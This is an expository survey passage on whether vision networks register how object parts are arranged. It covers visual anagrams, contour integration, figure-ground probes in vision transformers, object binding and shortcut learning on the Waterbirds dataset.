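The scoring exaggerates this reversal. The network had five guesses and could not reject the picture, while each person had to write down what it showed. A person who recognised a camel's legs might not call a jumble of camel parts a camel. The sawtooth edge also added misleading evidence because it resembles curly fur, and VGG-19 often answered with breeds such as poodles. The experiment supports the idea that VGG-19 relied on local contours, but it tested only one network on six pictures, so it is weak evidence about CNNs in general.

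In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves, so a bear's head might face one way and its feet the other. These figures, which York University calls "Frankensteins", were harder for people to recognize than the original silhouettes, but no harder for the networks. Making the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to how the parts were arranged.

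Flipping half of a symmetrical silhouette doesn't change it, so symmetrical shapes are uninformative in such a test. A more basic problem is that a network that recognises a bear by its head alone will give the same answer for the half-flipped "Frankenstein" version, which doesn't tell us whether it could have used the arrangement of parts if it had needed to. A better test would use images that can be classified correctly only by using that arrangement.

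### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces to test whether image classifiers register how parts are arranged. In one arrangement the pieces show a wolf, for example, and in the other an elephant.

To make these pairs, they used a diffusion model, which generates a picture from noise by removing the noise in small steps, guided by a text description. At each step, the model estimated the noise in the picture twice, once with the pieces in their first arrangement and once in their second, aiming for a different animal in each. The researchers reversed the rearrangement on the second estimate, added it to the first and used the sum to update the picture. Over many steps, this produces pieces that suit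 both animals.

The test has nine animals and 72 pairs, one for each ordered combination of two different animals. Doshi and colleagues call their measure the configural shape score:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures named correctly / all pairs

A network that gives the same answer however the pieces are arranged can be right about one picture in every pair, so its accuracy can reach 50%, but its configural shape score is zero. Random guessing among the nine animals gives a score of 1/81, or about 1.2%. Making a network worse at recognising texture can raise its shape-bias ratio, but can't by itself raise its configural shape score.

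The researchers tested 86 trained models. The table shows some of the models they give exact scores for, with each score also converted to a number of pairs.

| Model | Training | Score (%) | Pairs, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images and captions | 77.8 | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | images and captions | 77.8 | 56 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | fixed labels | 23.6 | 17 |
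| ResNet-50 | fixed labels | 16.7 | 12 |
| BagNet-33 | fixed labels | 5.5 | 4 |

The best models came close to people, who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Baker and colleagues' conclusion about VGG-19 and AlexNet therefore doesn't extend to every later network. The SigLIP model and the ViT trained on fixed labels have the same basic architecture and nearly equal ImageNet accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%), but one gets 56 pairs right and the other 17. Attention alone therefore can't explain the difference, and ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of this ability.

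The models' training data also differ. Captioned pictures from the web probably include many paintings, while ImageNet is mostly photographs. The text descriptions specified paintings in simple black paint on a grey background, so some of the low scores may reflect the style of the pictures. Testing the same networks on ordinary paintings of these animals, in the same style but without shared pieces, would help show how much the style lowers the scores.

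Another objection is that rearranging the pieces creates new patterns where they meet, and a network might recognise the animal from these joins. BagNets help test this because their patches can straddle a join but can't relate distant pieces. They scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so narrow strips along the joins are not enough for them. However, two neighbouring pieces might together form an elephant's head, which a network could recognise without registering where the legs are.

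### From pieces to wholes inside the network

Doshi and colleagues also compared the networks' internal features for three kinds of picture pairs, 60 of each: the same pieces showing different animals, different pieces showing different animals, and different pieces showing the same animal. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, pictures made from the same pieces had the most similar features. Just past the middle of the network, the features of pictures showing the same animal began to grow more alike. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference to how similar the features were.

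Even in ResNet-50's final layers, the features depended more on the pieces than on the animal. The way the researchers converted the model's 1,000 labels into nine animals therefore does not fully explain its low score, although unfamiliar painting styles could still have contributed.

In a ViT, patches can exchange information only through attention, so the researchers could test directly whether distant patches matter. DINOv2-B/14 divides a picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. The researchers limited each patch, in one layer at a time, to attending to patches within one or two steps, counted horizontally and vertically. This sharply reduced the configural shape score in the middle layers but had much less effect in the early and late layers. When they blocked only the nearby patches instead, the score hardly changed.

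Limiting attention to patches within two steps removes about 95% of the connections, while blocking attention to those patches removes about 5%. This is because, away from the edges, only 13 of the 256 patches are that close, counting the patch itself. The comparison would be fairer with another test that cut 95% of the connections at random. But the amount removed is the same in every layer, so it can't by itself explain why the middle layers were the most sensitive.

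The distances are consistent with these layers relating separate pieces. Two patches span 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram piece, so a patch limited to that range can get information mostly from its own piece. The ViT trained on fixed labels, which had a low score, depended less on long-range attention. This suggests that training determines whether a network uses its long-range connections to register how parts are arranged.

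### Shape bias is a poor substitute

Across the 86 models, the configural shape score and shape bias had a correlation of 0.64, so each measure accounts for about 41% (0.64²) of the variation in the other. Training on stylised pictures, adversarial training, and passing on only the strongest responses in each layer all raise shape bias, but they had little or no effect on the configural score.

We would expect this if those methods teach a network to ignore texture without teaching it how parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues also found that the regions contributing most to the answers of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures were often small fragments rather than the whole object.

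Models with higher configural scores also did better on other tests. The configural score had a correlation of 0.76 with an ImageNet-9 measure of how much a model relies on the object rather than the background, while shape bias had a correlation of 0.32 with the same measure. For robustness to noise, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.62. But the models with the highest configural scores also tended to have much more training data, which could separately improve all these results, so the correlations don't establish that registering configuration makes a model less dependent on backgrounds.

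The test set is also small, with only 72 pairs. If these are treated as a random sample, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The difference between the two ViT-B/16 models is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the order of models with similar scores.

### Recognising an object from fragments

An anagram piece can still contain something that looks like an ear or an eye. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, went further and replaced an object's contour with small separate marks. One mark gives almost no clue whether the object is a banana or a boot, so nearly all the information lies in how the marks are placed. Combining such marks into a continuous form is called contour integration.

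The researchers used pictures of 48 objects in 12 categories. Some pictures drew the objects' contours with short line segments that followed their direction, while others used dots, which have no direction. They varied the number of segments or dots from 12% to 100% of the maximum that fit along the contours without overlapping. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

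The models took the test in two ways. For models trained on ImageNet labels, the researchers mapped the labels onto the 12 categories. They also trained linear probes on models' internal features, using 120 new fragmented images at each level. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of marks. For people, the fitted curve was

accuracy = 0.29 ln(x) − 0.51

where x is the percentage of marks. The next table gives accuracies calculated from this curve and from the two fitted to ready-made models.

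| | 12% of marks | 35% of marks | 100% of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Models with linear probes | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Models using their own labels | 7% | 11% | 15% |

People gained far more than the models did from each additional mark. People and most models did very well on the complete contours and the colour photographs, so the models' main difficulty was with the gaps in the contours, not the lack of colour and surface texture.

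The probes made a large difference, so the features held information about the fragmented objects that the models' own label scores did not use. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe models as barely above chance with 35% of the marks, even with probes. That seems too harsh, because their curve gives about four times chance at that level, though it fits the individual results only loosely.

Averages also hide large differences between models. Across all conditions, including complete contours and colour photographs, people averaged 59%, and the best model with a probe reached 55%. GPT-4o, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2024, received the same instructions as the people and came close to their accuracy without a probe.

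Among 1,038 models with probes, accuracy had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of training images, and architecture mattered much less. Lonnqvist and colleagues conclude that networks can learn contour integration from enough data, without special connections for it. But the comparison included networks trained on as few as about 500 images. Such networks are poor at most visual tasks, which would produce some correlation even if contour integration played no special part.

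The study's more specific evidence is the integration bias, accuracy with line segments minus accuracy with dots. People and models both did better with segments, though the models did so by a smaller margin on average. The bias was larger in models trained on more images, and models with a larger bias were more accurate overall. This suggests that the models used the direction of the segments, but it doesn't show that they joined them into a contour. A segment, unlike a dot, shows the local direction of an edge, so even a network that treated each mark separately could do better with segments.

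The researchers also trained versions of ResNet-18, a small CNN, on ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them. These networks recognised fragmented objects better and had a higher shape bias than a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. They did slightly worse on colour photographs. Adding complete contour drawings instead of fragments had little or no effect, so practice with unusual black-and-white pictures can't explain the gain.

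Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that ordinary photographs may give networks too little practice at integrating contours. Photographers tend to choose a clear view of their subject, whereas people constantly see objects partly hidden behind others. A network might therefore need fewer images to learn the skill if more of them showed partly hidden objects, but the researchers did not test this.

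## Do networks separate figure from ground internally?

To recognise a partly hidden object, a viewer has to work out which contours belong to it and which belong to the thing in front. As von der Heydt (2015) recounts in *Figure–ground organization and the emergence of proto-objects in the visual cortex*, people easily recognise a face behind horizontal strips when the strips appear nearer than the face, but struggle when the visible parts of the face appear nearer. In the second case, the edges seem to belong to the pieces of face, which look like separate objects.

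### How the brain assigns a border

*Directional organization and shape formation* lists surroundedness, convexity, symmetry and parallelism among the properties that Rubin found make a region look like a figure. These cues differ in strength. In an experiment in *Gestalt laws enhance the representation of figures over backgrounds*, ten people looked at textured strips and said whether the region below a fixation point was figure or background. They saw 92% of enclosed regions, 87% of convex regions and 66.5% of symmetrical regions as figures. The result for symmetrical regions did not differ significantly from the 50% expected by chance.

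Some neurons in the monkey visual cortex signal which side a border belongs to. Each neuron responds to edges only within a small part of the visual field, its receptive field. Von der Heydt describes a neuron that fired strongly at the right-hand edge of a bright square but hardly at all at the left-hand edge of a dark square. The two edges were identical within the receptive field, but the neuron's response depended on whether the square lay to the left or the right, even when light and dark were swapped. According to *Columnar processing of border ownership in primate visual cortex*, such border-ownership neurons are most prominent in areas V2 and V4.

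The information about the square comes from far outside the receptive field. In one experiment, researchers broke a square's outline into eight fragments, kept one in the neuron's receptive field, and showed the other seven in every combination. Most fragments on the neuron's preferred side strengthened its response, and fragments on the other side weakened it. The seven outer fragments produced no response on their own.

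The side preference appears 10 to 35 milliseconds after the neuron starts to respond. Signals travelling sideways through the same area would take about 100 milliseconds, so von der Heydt proposes a faster route. In his model, grouping cells in a higher area add up the border signals that fit a single object, then send feedback that strengthens those same signals. The grouping cells are hypothetical. Border ownership signals also appear quickly in natural scenes, not just with simple squares. *Figure-Ground Organization in Visual Cortex for Natural Scenes* (Williford and von der Heydt, 2016) reports them in about half of the V2 neurons tested with such scenes, within 70 milliseconds of the picture's appearance. *A probabilistic model of visual segmentation explains early visual cortical dynamics* (Biswas and Coen-Cagli, 2026) reproduces several features of early visual responses with a model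 that also relies on feedback from inferred segments.

Most image classifiers have no feedback, so the image passes through the layers once, from first to last. But later layers can combine information from distant parts of the image, so a deep network might still separate figure from ground.

### Early evidence from deeper networks and from DINO

In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020) looked for figure-ground separation in ResNets with 6 to 152 layers. They pasted cut-out objects from 27 categories onto white, typical or untypical backgrounds. Every network did better with typical backgrounds than with untypical ones, but the difference was smaller in deeper networks. The 6-layer network even did better with typical backgrounds than with white ones, so it was using the scene as evidence for the label. The 38 people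 in the study, who saw each picture for 32 milliseconds, did best with white backgrounds.

The researchers also slid a grey patch across each picture and measured how much it changed the correct label's score. Hiding background pixels changed the score less in deeper networks. But on white and typical backgrounds, hiding object pixels also changed it less, so some of the difference may reflect a general tolerance for missing patches.

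In a second experiment, Seijdel and colleagues trained smaller networks on about 9,000 animal pictures, either whole or with the background removed. Removing the background helped the 6-layer network throughout training, while the deeper networks soon did equally well on whole pictures. They concluded that a deep enough network implicitly segments the scene. But the deeper networks may just have been better at recognising the object, as with the more accurate networks on ImageNet-9. Researchers have to look at the features inside the network to tell these explanations apart.

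DINO, a training method from 2021, made evidence of figure-ground separation inside networks easier to see. It trains a ViT without labels by having it produce matching outputs for different views of the same picture. Mathilde Caron and colleagues, who developed it, found that objects stood out in the resulting networks. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) notes that attention maps in DINO and its successors expose object boundaries, although the training data didn't mark where the objects were. But a clean outline doesn't show which cues produced it, since stripes alone would make a zebra stand out on a plain lawn.

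### Reading figure and ground from 25 vision transformers

For *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers tested whether the separation depends on texture or on shape. They took 25 ViTs and froze their weights. Some had learned from ImageNet labels, some from captions, some from filling in hidden patches, and some from DINO's method. On each layer's features, the researchers trained a linear probe:

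P(figure) = σ(w · f + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here f is the feature vector of one patch, and the weights w and constant b are the same for every patch. If w · f + b is 2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88 that the patch belongs to the figure. Each training photograph contained one dominant object with a known outline, and the researchers left out patches that crossed the outline. For each network, they kept the layer whose probe did best on separate validation photographs.

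They then applied these probes, without retraining, to test photographs in which they had kept the outlines but filled the object with one random texture or flat colour and the background with another. In some versions, a straight line also divided the object into two differently filled parts. A probe that had learned to treat fur as figure and grass as ground should fail on these images.

A third set of images contained random shapes surrounded by background, and a fourth contained only a curved border, whose convex side counted as the figure. The table gives the percentage of patches that the probes classified correctly.

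| Network or rule | Trained on | Natural photographs | Textures replaced | Surrounded shapes | Convex side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | hidden patches and text, then labels | 98.1 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.0 |
| DINOv3-L | images without labels | 97.4 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 64.0 |
| CLIP-L | captions | 97.0 | 96.6 | 96.1 | 68.5 |
| DeiT-3-L | labels | 98.2 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 61.8 |
| AugReg-L | labels | 97.1 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 62.6 |
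| FlexiViT-B | labels | 95.8 | 85.8 | 78.7 | 55.5 |
| Position only | – | 79.8 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 53.1 |
| Region area only | – | 92.4 | 94.4 | 66.0 | 54.8 |

The position rule predicts whether a patch is figure or ground from its place in the image, and it does fairly well because photographers tend to centre their subject. Probes on networks with random weights did far worse than those on trained networks, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the results.

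Replacing the textures hardly affected many of the networks. But the area rule, which receives the true regions and picks one by its size, scored 94.4% on these images, higher than nine of the 25 networks. A network that separated textures and then picked a region by size could have done well without using anything else about the regions' shape. The surrounded shapes are a better test, because the researchers chose their sizes and positions to defeat such rules. The area rule scored only 66.0% on them, while all 25 networks scored at least 78.7%.

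Most networks trained for object recognition coped less well with the replaced textures. They struggled mainly with flat colours and were less affected by random textures. Despite the resemblance to the texture bias of older classifiers, the lack of any texture may therefore have been a bigger problem for them than the wrong texture. Training on labels doesn't necessarily weaken the signal. The two DeiT-3 networks held up better than the others in this group, and BEiT-3-L, which lost nothing, was trained on ImageNet labels in its final stage.

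Figure-ground information increased over the first few layers and usually peaked around the middle. Probes on early layers did reasonably well on natural photographs but were near chance on the controlled images. The probes had evidently learned a shortcut, as classifiers can, by relying on properties that accompany figures in photographs.

### Which shape cues count?

The researchers describe strong biases towards both surrounded and convex regions, but the bias towards surrounded regions was much larger. Several networks were almost perfect on surrounded shapes. On the convexity images, the best network reached 73.0%, and 13 of the 25 scored below 64%.

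Symmetry had no clear effect. Scores ranged from 50.1% to 56.7%, and the area rule scored 52.3%. For stripes with parallel edges, only two networks beat the area rule's 62.7%, and the better of them reached 65.2%. Surroundedness, convexity and symmetry ranked in the same order as they did for the ten people in the earlier experiment, but the percentages aren't comparable because people judged one region at a time and the probes classified every patch.

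The researchers also trained new probes on each kind of controlled image. For BEiT-3-L, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 97.7% on convexity and from 50.1% to 80.2% on symmetry. So the model's features contained information about symmetry that the probe for separating figure from ground in photographs did not use.

These results don't show that ViTs assign borders as V2 neurons do. The probes were never used on patches that contained the border, and each training photograph had one obvious object. In the workshop photograph, a probe like this might mark both the woman and the screwdriver as figure without locating the border between them.

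### Why a network may not use what a probe can read

Suppose each vector in the final grid of features contains a number g_i, which is 1 on the figure and 0 on the ground. It also contains evidence e_i,c for each class c. A probe could then separate figure from ground perfectly. But the network might compute its label scores in either of two ways:

- s_c = (1/N) Σ_i e_i,c, which ignores g_i
- s_c = (1/N) Σ_i g_i e_i,c, which counts only evidence from the figure

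In a made-up picture, a woodpecker is pasted over a lake. The bird covers 14 of the 49 positions, each adding 2 points to "woodpecker". The lake covers the other 35, each adding 1 point to "duck". "Duck" wins by 35/49 to 28/49 with the first formula, but "woodpecker" wins by 28/49 to 0 with the second. The probe is 100% accurate in both cases.

A linear classifier after average pooling can't perform the multiplication in the second formula. It could give g_i its own weight, but this would only add points according to how many positions the figure covers, without removing the evidence from the lake. An earlier layer would have to do that, for example by drawing less information from patches on the ground.

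The 2026 probing study notes that its method cannot show how figure-ground information affects a network's higher-level abilities. To find out, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes.

### Changing the signal inside BEiT

Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, made such a change in BEiT, a ViT that learns to fill in hidden patches. For each hidden patch, BEiT chooses a visual token, a code for a small piece of image, from a fixed codebook. The researchers generated 10,000 pictures of black darts on white, each a four-sided shape with a notch like an arrowhead's, and hid the patches over the notch. BEiT normally filled these patches with black, which turned the dart into a triangle, a convex shape. Filling them with white would have kept the notch.

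They then looked for the source of this preference. Each layer of a ViT contains several attention heads, which gather information from other patches in parallel and add their outputs to the patch's vector. For one head, write o for its output and W for the matrix that converts vectors into token scores. The researchers calculated

contribution = (oᵀW for the black tokens) − (oᵀW for the white tokens)

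A positive value means the head's output directly favours the triangle. The combined contributions stayed near zero through most of the network and clearly favoured the triangle only in the last layer. But one head in the first layer, L0H9, consistently pushed slightly towards black, and some later heads pushed the other way.

The researchers tested L0H9 by multiplying its output by a factor α while leaving the rest of the network's weights unchanged. At α = 1, the network behaves normally. At α = 0.3, its predictions moved closer to those for a dart with the notch intact than to those for a triangle. L0H9 therefore causally influences how BEiT completes these shapes, which a probe could not have shown.

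It is less clear that the head specifically carries a preference for convex figures. Its direct contribution was too small to determine the outcome, so it probably acted mostly through later layers, and a change in the first layer alters the input to all of them. BEiT may also tend to extend nearby black areas into a hidden gap, which would complete the triangle without distinguishing figure from ground. The experiment used one network and artificial shapes, and it measured what BEiT filled in for hidden patches, so it doesn't show whether L0H9 affects the label of a photograph.

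### Do two patches belong to the same object?

A scene with several objects requires more than separating figure from ground. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ViTs represent that two patches belong to the same object. Grouping an object's features in this way is called object binding.

An ordinary linear probe is poorly suited to this question. Suppose one number in each vector is +1 for patches on the woman and −1 for patches on the screwdriver. Adding the numbers for two patches gives 2 or −2 when they belong to the same object and 0 when they don't, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". Multiplying them works, because the product is 1 for the same object and −1 for different objects. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies features of the two patches:

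P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

where x and y are the patches' feature vectors and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. On crowded scenes, always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The last column below gives the share of that rule's errors that the probe removed.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 64% |
| ViT-L trained on labels | 84.2 | 42% |
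| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 14% |

The classifier trained on labels thus represents a good deal about which patches belong to the same object, though less than DINOv2-Large. MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches, had one of the highest scores for separating figure from ground in natural photographs (98.1% for its large version) but is weak at grouping patches by object. Separating the main object from its surroundings and telling several objects apart seem to be different abilities, although the two studies used different pictures and probes.

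Binding also changes with depth. Li and colleagues made a test image with two identical red cars, a third red car of another brand and a red boat. In DINOv2's middle layers, the probe grouped patches by individual object. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. This is only one image, but the shift makes sense for a network that has to recognise categories, because the label "car" doesn't depend on which car a patch comes from.

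Li and colleagues also shuffled the part of each vector that their probe used for binding, in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large's 24 layers, then retrained the components that divide the picture into regions. The overlap between predicted and true individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. When they gave every patch the average binding vector of its true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%. This suggests that binding information is useful for segmentation, but the shuffle may also have disturbed other features. They caution that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks, and they did not test object labels.

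The 90.2% may also give too favourable a picture, because two random patches from the same object are usually close together. Singal measured how the probe's answer depends on distance and found that this curve fits well:

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance between two patches of the same object, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level it settles at. For DINOv3, the average probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The probe had trained on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs, so its average prediction at that distance was slightly towards "different". CLIP showed a similar decline.

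Singal also found that the probe separated two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than two objects of different classes. A simple measure of feature similarity showed only about half that difference, so similarity by that measure doesn't fully explain the effect. But the probe did about as well on partly hidden objects as on fully visible ones of the same size, and it grouped parts such as a mug's handle with the whole mug.

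### How a network can mark the figure and still label by the background

OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 has a usable figure-ground signal in its features, but the background still seems to affect its labels. In the figure-ground table, where the model is listed as CLIP-L, a probe classified 97.0% of patches correctly. Its accuracy still dropped on CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds, and part of that drop seems to have come from the backgrounds themselves.

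One likely reason is that the figure-ground signal usually peaks in the middle layers, while the label is computed from the last. By then, a vector at one of the woodpecker's positions may also describe the lake, so using only the vectors at those positions would not fully remove the lake's influence. To exclude it, the network would have to limit the exchange of information between figure and ground in earlier layers.

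Training on ordinary photographs gives a network little reason to discard the background, because a lake can help predict "duck" even if the network represents it as background. Separating figure from ground may still help the network recognise the bird, so training can produce a figure-ground signal without making the network ignore the background. Retraining only the last layer could reduce the weight on lake features if they are still distinct from the bird's features, but it could not separate features that earlier layers have already mixed.

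## Why does training favour shortcuts, and which changes reduce them?

When a picture of a duck on a lake is blurred, the lake helps a network identify the duck. But classifiers also rely on the background when the object alone is enough to determine the label in every training image. A made-up example, small enough to work through by hand, shows how this can happen.

### Two cues, one of them always right

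Suppose a model must distinguish waterbirds (y = +1) from landbirds (y = −1) using two numbers from each image. The object cue, x₁ = y, is always right. The background cue, x₂, is 5y in 95% of images and −5y in the rest, which we call the exceptions. The factor of 5 makes the background a stronger signal than the bird, as it might be if the background filled most of the picture.

Logistic regression, the two-class version of the softmax classifier, computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "waterbird" if the score is positive. The loss for one image is log(1 + exp(−ys)). Both weights start at zero, so every image begins with a score of zero and affects the weights equally. The first step of training moves each weight in proportion to half the average of y times its cue:

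- for w₁: ½ × 1 = 0.5
- for w₂: ½ × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25

After one step of size h, the weights on x₁ and x₂ are 0.5h and 2.25h. For a waterbird on land, x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −5, so the score is 0.5h − 11.25h = −10.75h. The model classifies the bird as a landbird, even though x₁ always matches the correct label.

The strength of the background affects the score twice, because it makes the background's weight grow faster and then multiplies that weight. If the background has strength B and indicates the correct class in a share p of the images, it contributes 0.5B²(2p − 1)h to the score after the first step, compared with 0.5h from the object. At a strength of 5, the background would outweigh the object even if it indicated the correct class in only 53% of images. At a strength of 1 and a reliability of 95%, the classifier would correctly label even the images whose background indicates the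 wrong class, with a score of 0.5h − 0.45h = 0.05h.

Further training slowly corrects the mistake. The ordinary images soon have a low loss and little effect on the weights, while the exceptions keep raising w₁ and lowering w₂. With a step size of 0.1, the contributions to the score change roughly as follows.

| Steps | From the object cue | From the background cue | Score of a waterbird on land |
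|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.13 | −1.08 |
| 240 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 37,000 | 7.4 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 57 million | 14.7 | 1.5 | 13.2 |

Only the object cue is right for every example, so its weight can grow without limit and keep lowering the loss. The background's contribution settles at about 1.5, so its share of the score tends to zero. But as the images become easier for the model, each one changes the weights less. The object takes about 37,000 steps to outweigh the background by five to one, and about 57 million to outweigh it by ten to one.

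In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved that, for this kind of problem and a closely related loss, the background's contribution relative to the object's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. The decline is slower when the background is a more reliable guide to the label.

They also tested whether this slowness matters in a real network. They made two copies of a set of small photographs and added a coloured line to every picture. The line agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. For a second training set, they duplicated the agreeing pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates give a classifier nothing new to separate, so a classifier trained for long enough should reach the same solution with either set. But a ResNet trained on the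 unbalanced set was less robust to changes in the line than one trained on the balanced set.

### Why longer training may not help

In the two-cue example, the model classifies the exceptions correctly after a few hundred steps. Real networks often classify every training image correctly but still fail on new exceptions. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduced this failure in a linear model by adding noise to a similar example. Each of the 1,000 training examples had a cue that was always right, a cue ten times as strong that was right 90% of the time, and 298 random numbers unrelated to the label.

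The model reached 100% accuracy on the training examples. On new examples in which the stronger cue was wrong 90% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It had used the stronger cue for the ordinary examples and memorised the exceptions from their noise.

A model can memorise examples easily when there is a lot of noise. If its weights include a small copy of one exception's 298 random numbers, that example's score rises in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is about 298. An unrelated example's score shifts up or down by only about 17 on the same scale. The model can therefore correct the exceptions one by one with little effect on other examples, but this memorising doesn't help with new exceptions. In a photograph, a model could use the arrangement of leaves behind one waterbird in the same way.

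Training also tends towards the smallest weights that favour the correct label by at least a certain margin on every example. A strong cue needs only a small weight to reach that margin. Puli and colleagues proved that, with a strong enough shortcut, few enough exceptions and enough noise, the classifier with the smallest such weights depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect cue. Training for longer therefore doesn't remove the reliance on the shortcut.

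### What makes a cue easy to learn?

In a 2020 article, Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, the tendency of speakers to shorten "airplane" to "plane". They also mention that an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food may fail to learn that a second signal predicts it equally well. But saying that networks learn whatever is easiest explains little without a separate measure of what is easy.

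*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. A single cut-off is enough if all positive examples have high values of the cue and all negative ones have low values. If the classes alternate in seven bands along the cue, separating them takes six cut-offs.

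One experiment used images that each showed a handwritten zero or one above a car or truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to classify the image. Four well-known CNN designs, including ResNet-50, used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle in each image with a random one had essentially no effect on their accuracy, while replacing the digit with a random one reduced them to guessing. GoogLeNet could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

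Ignoring the vehicle didn't reduce these networks' accuracy, because the digit always matched the label. In a second experiment, with artificial data, the simple cue matched the label only 95% of the time, while each of several seven-band cues always matched it. Small networks still used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on new data. When the simple cue was removed, the same networks learned the seven-band cues and scored 100%.

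Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. Their cues differed in complexity much more clearly than a bird and its background do, so the results show how strong the bias can be, not how strong it usually is. Simplicity also can't be the whole explanation, because both cues in the two-cue example need only one cut-off.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use a broader term, availability, for how easily a model can extract and use a cue from the input. They distinguish it from predictivity, how often the cue indicates the right label. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape was a cue to the label. When the circle was larger, a ResNet-18 relied on its colour more than a statistically optimal classifier would, even if the square's colour predicted the label better.

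They found the same pattern when they trained ResNet-18s on pictures of birds pasted onto land and water, varying how well the background predicted the type of bird. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell much more steeply than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing its colour each raised accuracy on these birds. The type of bird predicted the label just as well in each case, so the gains came from making the background less available.

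In their experiments, linear models had almost no bias towards the more available cue, but adding a single nonlinear hidden layer produced one, and deeper networks had more. This seems to contradict the two-cue example, but the bias in that example is temporary, and the researchers measured models after training. Their artificial data also lacked the kind of noise in the example from Puli and colleagues, so a linear model could not memorise exceptions. The two-cue example explains why models learn a strong cue faster at first, but the lasting bias of deep networks probably has other causes too.

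A shortcut's availability to a network is also hard to separate completely from its predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability and found that it rose when the shortcut agreed with the label more often.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

If classifiers learn strong, easy cues first, making those cues less reliable, less available or less rewarding should reduce their reliance on shortcuts. Training on random backgrounds or on Stylized-ImageNet makes a cue unreliable by changing the pictures. Many other remedies don't change the pictures, and researchers often compare them on Waterbirds, a dataset Shiori Sagawa and colleagues created for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019).

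They cut birds out of one set of photographs and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. In training, 95% of the birds appear in their usual setting, as in the two-cue example. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land and 184 show landbirds on water. Average accuracy can therefore be high even if a network fails on most of the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues instead divided the images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and reported the lowest accuracy among them:

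worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (accuracy in group g)

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* shows how widely the groups can differ. The table gives percentage accuracy for an ordinary network and for two that also used a language model in training. "Explicit" guidance adds a loss that makes the similarities between image features match those between written descriptions of the images' classes. "Implicit" guidance passes the image features through a frozen block of a language model before they reach the classifier.

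| | Ordinary training | Explicit guidance | Implicit guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 95.3 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 77.0 | 83.5 | 86.8 |
| Landbird on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Waterbird on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Overall | 62.6 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

Both methods add little computation to training and require no information about backgrounds. But at best they classify only one in five waterbirds on land correctly. This isn't surprising, because the descriptions are of whole classes. A waterbird's description is the same whether the bird stands on land or water, so it doesn't train the network to disregard the background.

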